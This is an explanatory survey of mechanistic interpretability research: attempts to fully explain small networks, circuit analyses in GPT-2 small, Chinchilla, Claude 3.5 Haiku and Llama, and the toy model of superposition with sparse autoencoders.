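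Most of these patterns may be impossible, but ARC expects the number of regions to grow exponentially with depth (the number of successive steps in the calculation). If each region needs its own check, the surprise soon exceeds the number of bits in the weights, which is 13,824 for the 432-parameter network. An explanation that large cannot count as full understanding, and it would take far more computation than sampling.

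For the trained 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries. The perfect two-neuron network has an exact symmetry. If both inputs change sign, the two neurons swap roles and the answer reverses, so checking the cases with positive x₀ also covers those with negative x₀. The 32-parameter network's symmetries are only approximate, so using them saves work but loses some precision.

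ARC produced two estimates of this network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and amounts of computation. Both estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, but is less sure than it was for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a handmade network that solves the same task with 99.99% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the trained network.

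### 432 parameters

The largest of the three networks is too deep for this approach, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost no input from the rest of the network, and together they keep track of the largest number so far. (They start from zero, so they ignore negative numbers.) At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of their previous activations, and neuron 4 computes how far the new number exceeds that sum. For the sequence 1, 4, 2, their activations are:

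| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Neuron 7 subtracts the latest number from the largest so far. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the previous number when finding the largest, and neuron 1 ignores the number before that. These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because the maximum drops only when the number left out is the largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten and is 99% accurate. It needs 22 neurons, but the trained network has only 16, so the trained network cannot be a copy of this design.

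These descriptions cover five of the sixteen neurons. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network. The five descriptions are approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. ARC did not produce an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy from these findings.

Sampling is hard to match here, because 10,000 random sequences typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has published a challenge to match it with a mechanistic estimate, which it would consider a major research breakthrough. An estimate for one network could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered versions.

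ARC also posted the challenge on the forum LessWrong, where two people responded in the comments. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found a formula that predicts their contributions from the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explains 99.2% of the variance, but closer to 95% for some subsets. This extended the description to a sixth neuron. The commenter only partly understood how the weights produce the pattern and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

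The other, Keane, found that ablating almost any neuron severely reduced accuracy, so the unexplained neurons are not redundant. In Keane's account, the hidden state moves along a spiral over successive steps, and the output weights convert its angle into scores for the positions. An adjustment about a quarter of the size indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

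Keane made this easier to see by setting every number except the largest two to zero, and the network then got every answer right. This suggests that the other eight numbers cause its usual mistakes. Keane also found that the pattern of active neurons is fairly stable on these simplified sequences, so the remaining steps reduce to a single linear calculation. But this calculation is different for each of the 90 pairs of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy.

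Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate, and pointed out that this would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane was optimistic, and the two improved the local explanation, but neither presented such an estimate in the discussion.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers had tried to explain small networks completely before *AlgZoo*, and one of these attempts shows how a convincing description can fall short. Its networks combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and carrying out two in a row always has the same effect as a single permutation. The network receives the two and has to output the single permutation that matches their combined effect. These permutations form a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo.

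In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks use matrices, which are grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. This assignment is called a representation of the group. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs a and b and multiplies them. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is largest when c is the correct answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. An earlier explanation of networks that learn modular addition turned out to be a special case of this algorithm.

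The evidence from Chughtai and colleagues looked strong. In their main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and removing the rest of the variance did not hurt performance. When they replaced the relevant neurons' activations with exact matrix entries, the loss, which measures the network's error, fell by 70%. Removing the component that corresponded to the product of the two matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to more than 7.

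In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network but reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, +1 or −1. They argued that many neurons instead test simple facts about the answer, such as whether the combined permutation moves object 1 to position 5.

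The combined permutation moves object 1 to position 5 if the first permutation moves object 1 to some intermediate position and the second moves whatever is there to position 5. A neuron can test this by assigning a number to each intermediate position. It adds the number for the position where the first permutation puts object 1, and subtracts the number for the position from which the second permutation fills position 5. If the two positions match, the result is zero. There are 25 such tests, one for each combination of object and position, and together they identify the combined permutation. The theory is named after cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a property of this kind.

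Stander and colleagues examined 228 networks and found that the activations of more than 99.2% of the neurons depended to some degree on cosets. A ReLU neuron discards negative sums, so it misses some of the cases in which the positions do not match. If the coset theory is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value function, which removes the minus sign, should lower the loss. When they tested this, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They concluded that they had completely reverse engineered the networks, and that most of the earlier evidence fitted their theory equally well.

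### Turning explanations into proofs

The disagreement was hard to settle because each side had supporting measurements and ablations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed instead to test an explanation by using it to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy, with much less computation than running the network on every input. A good explanation gives a short proof and a guaranteed accuracy close to the true one.

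They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head and no MLP layer, and its mechanism is easy to describe. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. The networks' true accuracy averages 99.92%.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
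|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95% |
| Also use the rule that attention grows with the number's size | about 2 million | 70% |

The middle method works because these transformers, if they are right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, must also be right on the original sequence. The shortest proofs rely on more of the explanation but guarantee less, because the explanation is only approximately true and a proof must allow for the discrepancies combining in the worst possible way. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately. Each error was small, but the worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

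Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 permutation networks and applied this test to them. When they tried to turn the coset theory into a proof, the accuracy they could guarantee was 0% for every network. The matrix theory did not provide a proof either, because it does not explain how the ReLU neurons carry out the crucial step, in which they are supposed to multiply matrices.

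Wu and colleagues then found structure that both earlier groups had missed. In one common representation, each permutation rearranges five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. A neuron's input from a permutation depends on where one of these points lands along a fixed direction. That position is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It is also the same for all permutations that send the point to the same place, which is the pattern Stander and colleagues had found.

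Neither earlier theory explained how the neurons work together. According to Wu and colleagues, there is one neuron for each ordered pair of points, so five points require 25 neurons. The sum of their outputs depends only on how the proposed answer differs from the correct one. In a network that followed this scheme exactly, checking one pair of permutations would therefore establish the result for all 14,400 pairs. The theory also explains why networks in the first paper learned one representation more often than another with matrices of the same size. The less common one needs at least ten points, and therefore 100 neurons.

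With this explanation, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. But for roughly half of the networks, the guarantee was still 0%. Many of these departed from the scheme, for example by lacking neurons for certain pairs of points. All 100 networks had the properties described in the two earlier papers, so those properties were not enough to explain how a network gets its answers.

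A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may just be wasteful. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset experiments on a network where they knew the coset theory could not be correct, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Such interventions can refute a theory, but passing them supports it less than it seems to.

Later work addresses several parts of the dispute. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training almost always leads each neuron to specialise in a single basic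 representation, whatever the group. Their proof assumes that neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, and that training uses every possible pair. It therefore explains why the regularity noticed in 2023 might arise, but does not account for the half of Wu and colleagues' networks that was still unexplained.

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but thinks that proof is too strict a requirement for large networks. A proof must rule out every harmful interaction between parts, including ones there is no reason to expect. Similarly, nobody has been able to prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although that is the obvious guess. A mechanistic estimate can rely on such guesses and be revised if someone points out more structure. Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) gives one for the transformer that finds the largest number. According to ARC, this estimate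 is much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs are.

### Size, depth, density or the standard?

The number of parameters is a poor guide to which of these networks researchers can explain. The transformers that find the largest of four numbers have 8,320 parameters each, about nineteen times as many as ARC's unexplained network. A permutation network with 128 neurons has about 46,000, even after merging the matrices that always act together. Researchers nevertheless proved that all the transformers and nearly half of the permutation networks are highly accurate. Both tasks have regularities that let one check replace many.

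Both kinds of network are also shallow, with a single attention layer or a single layer of neurons, whereas the 432-parameter network applies its neurons ten times in succession. ARC's later results suggest that depth matters. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running it. This is more accurate than sampling when each layer has many neurons, but ARC reports that the methods break down as the number of layers grows, and it has opened a public contest to improve them. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls the same problem for trained networks "remarkably hard".

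Comparing the three *AlgZoo* networks cannot isolate the effect of depth, because the larger networks have more neurons and also process longer sequences. Training networks with 16 neurons on sequences of three, five and ten numbers would be a fairer test.

Dense connections are also a plausible cause. In the 432-parameter network, where the depth and the task are the same for every neuron, ARC explained five neurons with few strong connections but made little progress on the more densely connected ones. This suggests that density matters, but researchers naturally start with the neurons that look easiest, and density may not be the only thing that makes the others hard.

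Whether each network here counts as understood depends partly on the standard used. Two research groups believed they had explained how networks combine permutations, but a stricter test showed that their explanations left out important parts. If a description of the main mechanism were enough, ARC's 432-parameter network might also seem fairly well understood. But the standard can't explain all of the difference in how well these networks are understood, because ARC applied the same one to all three of its networks and met it easily only for the smallest.

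ARC argues that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily perform the same tasks. But a language model might find the second-largest number by a method that is easier to follow, so the difficulty of explaining one small network does not show how hard it will be to explain a particular mechanism in a much larger one.

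## Mechanisms worked out inside large language models

Researchers who study a large language model usually pick one behaviour and ignore everything that does not affect it. This is a smaller task than explaining all of ARC's 432-parameter network, so it may succeed even in a model millions of times larger. How much the resulting explanation tells us depends on which inputs it covers, how much of the behaviour it reproduces and what it leaves out.

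### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 117 million parameters. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to find out how. They made test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The difference between the two scores averaged 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

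You can solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that do roughly this. They worked backwards from the output using a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced one head's output along a particular route with its output from a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. If the score difference fell sharply, that route carried information needed for the task.

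Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the output. Three of them, the name movers, draw mainly on "Mary" and copy it. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it drew only on a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The name movers draw on "Mary" and not "John" because four other heads steer them away from "John". Wang and colleagues call these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. They draw on the second "John" and pass on information that includes the name and the position where it first appeared. The position has the larger effect.

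The position comes from heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John", while induction heads locate it less directly. An induction head normally predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. It relies on a previous token head, which records at each position which token came before. In this task, however, the output of the induction heads points to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that works.

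Other heads did not fit the simple procedure. Two negative name movers lower the score of whichever name they attend to, perhaps because this limits the penalty for confident mistakes during training. More surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They selected the eight most influential and called them backup name movers. They suspect the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

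The finished network circuit has 26 heads: three name movers, two negative name movers, eight backup name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and nine that are duplicate token, induction or previous token heads. That is 18% of the model's 144 heads, although most of the 26 matter at only one or two positions in the sentence.

### Testing the explanation

To test whether these heads were enough, Wang and colleagues ablated all the others, replacing each one's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This average preserves whatever these sentences have in common, including signs that a name should come next, so the explanation doesn't cover that part of the task. The 26 heads preserved 87% of the original score difference.

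A high percentage does not mean that the list is complete. A smaller network circuit, without the backups and the negative name movers, came even closer to the full model's score. Wang and colleagues therefore devised a harder test, in which they removed the same set of heads, K, from both the network circuit and the full model, and compared what was left:

gap(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

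Here F is the average score difference, C is the network circuit and M is the full model. If C contains everything the model uses for the task, the gap should be small for every set of heads K. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The gap was small when K was a random subset or a whole class of heads. Wang and colleagues then searched for large gaps by adding heads to K one at a time, always choosing the head that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original score difference. The heads in these sets came from several classes and had no obvious connection.

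The explanation also omits the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of those layers together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. Wang and colleagues did not work out why the S-inhibition heads draw on the second "John" either.

The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it choose "John" more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". As they acknowledge, someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the heads.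 They also found that the S-inhibition heads used information from the second "Mary", which their analysis of the original sentences did not cover.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. The model has to work out which answer is correct and find the letter that goes with it. When it had to give the letter, a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about the same as guessing, while the largest version scored 68%. They studied only how the model finds the letter, not how it works out which answer is correct, and used six topics on which it does particularly well.

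The basic methods also worked on Chinchilla without difficulty. Because the residual stream is a running total, one can calculate how much each component adds directly to the score of each letter. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, but 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter. Lieberum and colleagues then ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs from another question. The model mostly answered with the other question's correct letter.

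They sorted the heads into four groups by what they draw on:

- Correct letter heads draw on the letter of the correct answer and raise its score.
- Uniform heads draw about equally on all four letters.
- Single letter heads mostly draw on one particular letter, whichever answer is correct.
- Amplification heads draw on the last few tokens and seem to strengthen information that is already there.

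Earlier in the model, "content gatherer" heads bring information about the correct answer's text to the final position, where the correct letter heads use it to select a letter. Each head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position and another list, called a key, at each position it could draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more the head draws on that position. In Chinchilla each list has 128 numbers, but Lieberum and colleagues compressed the correct letter heads' queries and keys to three numbers each without harming performance. Plotted in three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D form the corners of a tetrahedron.

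The three numbers were harder to interpret, but they apparently represent a mixture of an item's place in a list and its label, such as "second item" and "the letter B". Lieberum and colleagues had guessed that they represent only the item's place. If so, the compressed heads should also work when the labels change. Changing the punctuation or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. With random capital letters as labels, however, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the improvement in loss that the heads should provide. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and these heads did not seem to contribute at all.

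Lieberum and colleagues summarised the heads in a few lines of code, but warned that names such as "item number" are only approximately right. The code would not reliably predict what happens with labels such as 1, 2, C and D. The two components with the largest direct effects also had much smaller effects once the researchers included indirect routes through the model. They had no satisfying explanation for this, and described their results as noisy and "at times contradictory". They did find largely the same components at work on artificial questions that required no knowledge, so the mechanism is not limited to the six topics.

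The study was therefore more successful at locating a mechanism in a very large model than at explaining what it computes. It also treated each MLP layer as a single unit, which hides the thousands of neurons inside.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that concentrates on the MLP layers. Since many neurons are polysemantic, the method does not try to interpret them directly. The researchers train a substitute for the MLP layers, made of units that they hope will be easier to interpret. They call these units features and the substitute a cross-layer transcoder. For layer k:

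aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁ₖ a₁ + D₂ₖ a₂ + … + Dₖₖ aₖ

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, aₖ contains the activations of that layer's features, and ŷₖ is the substitute's estimate of the MLP layer's output. E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training penalises both inaccurate estimates and feature activity, so few features are active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

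The result is a replacement model, which has the original attention layers but the new features in place of the neurons. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.) Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a separate, corrected version for each prompt they study. They record which tokens the original model's attention heads draw on and hold this fixed. They also add error terms to make up any difference between the features' estimate and the real output. The error terms guarantee that the corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way.

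An attribution graph shows how information flows through this corrected version. It has a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely output. The strength of a link is the activation of its source node multiplied by the weight between the two nodes. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature contributes 1 to that feature's input. With attention fixed, these contributions add up exactly to the total input.

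Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the links and rescale them so that the links into each node add up to 1. If A is the table of these link strengths, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The program keeps the nodes and links that most influence the output. This usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. Simpler graphs are less complete. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, while one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. The researchers then label the features by looking at text that activates them, and group similar ones by hand.

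### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features that promote the name of a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The other route is a memorised connection, which appears as direct links from Dallas to Austin.

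Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote naming a capital. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not lead to Sacramento.

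A trained researcher can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours, though further checks take longer. Thompson and Layzell needed months for the tone discriminator. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they say, the published findings capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When they studied how the model plans rhymes, they found features for a planned word in about half of the poems.

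### What the graphs leave out

Error terms are one reason the method fails. They have no incoming links, so researchers cannot trace a path back past one. In a graph for the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, about 61% of the influence on the output came from prompt tokens and the other 39% from error terms. Sometimes the errors hide almost everything, as when Claude refused a request, written with scrambled letters and capitals, to write malicious software. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not find out what had led to the refusal.

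Holding attention fixed causes a different problem, because the graph then shows what a head copies but not why it attends to that position. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature at the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option. Lieberum and colleagues had studied a closely related step in Chinchilla by examining queries and keys. When Ameisen and colleagues also examined their example by hand, they found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but had to guess at much of the rest.

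Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, now addresses this gap with graphs that include interpretable replacements for attention as well as for MLP layers. The research group OpenMOSS developed the method, and Neuronpedia demonstrates it on the Dallas prompt.

Attribution graphs also show only active features, so they omit features that matter because something has suppressed them. The replacement model may also reach the right output in a different way from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) raises the objection that explanations of this kind may partly reflect the abstractions researchers choose. It instead studies models trained to have few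 connections.

### Tracing behaviour through neurons

One way to avoid reconstruction errors is to use the model's own neurons instead of a replacement. Researchers had largely dismissed this option because of polysemantic neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tested it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), using Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

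The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". The sentences followed four patterns, including harder ones such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find the important neurons and another 40 to test the result. They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences of a pair by the effect of a small change in that activation on the final scores. To calculate this effect, they treated the model as linear around the sentence in question. They then tested the selected neurons in the unmodified model by fixing all the others at their average activations.

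About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of its preference for the correct verb, and ablating them removed almost all of that preference. Using features from a comparable replacement did not make the circuits smaller. However, a short list of neurons can still leave a great deal to explain, because the connections between them were less sparse. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and removed connections between them, they still needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the effect.

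They also repeated the study of state capitals, with 50 questions and a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold for importance. They picked 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, including Dallas, Texas and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's answer in ways that fitted the group's supposed role. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions.

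Two different models and two different methods led to strikingly similar accounts. The agreement would be stronger evidence if Arora and colleagues had not known what to look for, but they chose the 23 neurons by hand after the earlier study had appeared. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive network circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes their next system, which automates this step. The system calculates which prompt tokens contributed to each neuron's activation and which outputs the neuron promoted. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. One language model writes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the group's behaviour from them. On eight groups from the state capitals task, predictions of the prompt tokens' influence had an average correlation with the actual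 influence of 0.78 when based on human descriptions and 0.77 when based on automatic ones. For effects on the output, the automatic descriptions did better, with 0.81 against 0.65. People still have to choose the number of groups.

The same study found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more and more of the influence came from tokens further back, which is a problem for labelling neurons by the text immediately around them.

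### What the percentages measure

| Behaviour | Model | Inputs | Share recovered | Not explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the indirect object | GPT-2 small | 15 sentence templates | 87% of the score difference | The role of the MLP layers |
| Choosing the answer's letter | Chinchilla 70B | Questions on six topics | 80% of the direct positive contributions | How the model knows the answer |
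| Naming a state's capital | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Individual prompts | No overall figure | Error terms and where attention heads look |
| Making verbs agree | Llama 3.1 8B | Four sentence patterns | Nearly all of the score difference | What each of the 200 neurons does |
| Naming a state's capital | Llama 3.1 8B | 50 questions | No overall figure | 234 of the 257 neurons in the Dallas example |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared with each other, and neither is a share of the model. The 87% for GPT-2 small is how much of a preference between two names remains when most attention heads stop responding to the input but every MLP layer still works. The 80% for Chinchilla counts only direct contributions, so it leaves out the earlier components that supply the information. Neither resembles ARC's standard, which requires deducing how often the network is right.

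The results also depend on which outputs are measured. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but most of these studies look at only a few. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues searched several models for the part of a given size that best reproduces the full output (*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, 2026). A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reconstruct the most likely tokens. Someone who measures only those tokens may therefore conclude that very little of the model is involved.

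### Why the successes are a biased sample

Researchers choose behaviours they expect to be able to explain. Wang and colleagues chose the task of identifying indirect objects partly because a simple procedure solves it. Lieberum and colleagues left out factual knowledge and selected the topics on which Chinchilla does best. Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools. Selecting cases this way is sensible when developing a method, but it means we cannot judge from the published successes how much of a typical model's behaviour is explainable.

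The bias grows when later studies return to the same examples. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses indirect objects again because the answers are easy to score and the results can be compared with earlier findings. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the company Goodfire tested cross-layer transcoders on a task in which GPT-2 small compares numbers. It chose the task because researchers already understood the circuit, which relies heavily on the MLP layers that transcoders are designed to analyse. Researchers can check a new method against a known answer, but success on such a task is weak evidence of how the method would do on an unfamiliar one.

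*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the indirect object circuit, including the name movers and S-inhibition heads, and refers to published work on it, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic. An automated researcher that appears to rediscover this circuit may therefore be recalling published work.

Researchers' freedom to choose which behaviours to explain also affects the comparison between small and large systems. Thompson's evolved circuit has one task, so anyone explaining it had to explain how it tells the tones apart. A language model has many behaviours, and a researcher who gets nowhere with one can try another. If only 1% of behaviours were explainable, regardless of the system's size, a model with 10,000 behaviours would still give researchers about 100 successes to publish, while a system with one behaviour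 would probably give them none. The large model would look easier to understand even though its typical behaviour was just as hard to explain.

The switch from Austin to Sacramento still shows that a large model can contain a mechanism simple enough for people to identify and manipulate. To find out how common such mechanisms are, researchers would have to choose behaviours before knowing whether their methods work on them, and report the failures. The estimate of a quarter is a step in this direction, but it depends on which prompts the researchers tried and what they counted as satisfying. Ameisen and colleagues also scored graphs for ordinary text that nobody had picked for being interesting, but the scores measure how much of the computation passes through features, not whether anyone can understand it. Automatic descriptions could make it practical to test explanations on large random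 samples of prompts, provided that the tests measure how well the descriptions predict the model's behaviour on new prompts.

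## Whether single neurons have separate jobs

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they seem to have several unrelated jobs. But Arora and colleagues traced behaviour through them, which suggests that they may be less entangled than people thought. In late 2026, several researchers argued that most neurons do have a job of their own. Others replied that this would not make a network much easier to understand.

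### Superposition in a toy model

The best-known polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image recognition network from 2014, and responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation for such neurons, and in 2022 Anthropic researchers built a toy model to show why training might produce it. The model receives a list x of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to reconstruct the original:

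h = W x

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it stored it. The list b contains one adjustable constant per feature. Training minimises the average, over many random inputs, of

loss = I₁(x₁ − x̂₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

where I₁ is the importance of feature 1, and so on.

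Suppose there are three equally important features but h has only two numbers. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two dimensions allow only two perpendicular directions, so the network could store features 1 and 2 perfectly and leave out feature 3. Its best output for feature 3 would always be p, and the average loss would be p(1 − p).

Alternatively, it could store all three features in directions 120 degrees apart:

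w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

With b set to zero, the results are:

| Active features | h | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When only one feature is active, the other two readings are negative and ReLU removes them, so the reconstruction is perfect. Errors occur only when features are active together. Exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so the average loss is

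0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

If each feature is active 1% of the time, this is about 0.00015, compared with 0.0099 for ignoring feature 3, so sharing is about 65 times better. If each feature is active half the time, sharing is worse, at 0.56 compared with 0.25. The two arrangements do equally well when p is one third. Rarely active features can share space because they seldom interfere with each other. With thousands of dimensions, a network can also use directions that are almost perpendicular, which makes the interference much weaker than in this example.

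But a single number in h no longer has a clear meaning. The first number is 1 when feature 1 is active and −0.5 when feature 2 or feature 3 is active, so someone who studied it alone would find that it responds to three unrelated features.

However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. The simplest is that the features have perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons. If a network stores one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), the first neuron responds to both, even though there are as many neurons as features.

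### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its features in overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. For a list of activations a, it computes:

f = ReLU(E a + c)

â = D f + d

The list f usually has many more entries than a, one for each feature the autoencoder might find. Training adjusts E, D, c and d to minimise the squared difference between a and â plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries in f, so only a few features are active for any one input. In the example with three features, a well-trained autoencoder would turn (−0.5, 0.87) back into "feature 2". The transcoders behind attribution graphs use the same idea, but they predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations.

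Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues connect this approach to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has unknown values. Recovery is possible if most of the values are zero. They also consider the evidence for superposition ample, which was the standard view until recently.

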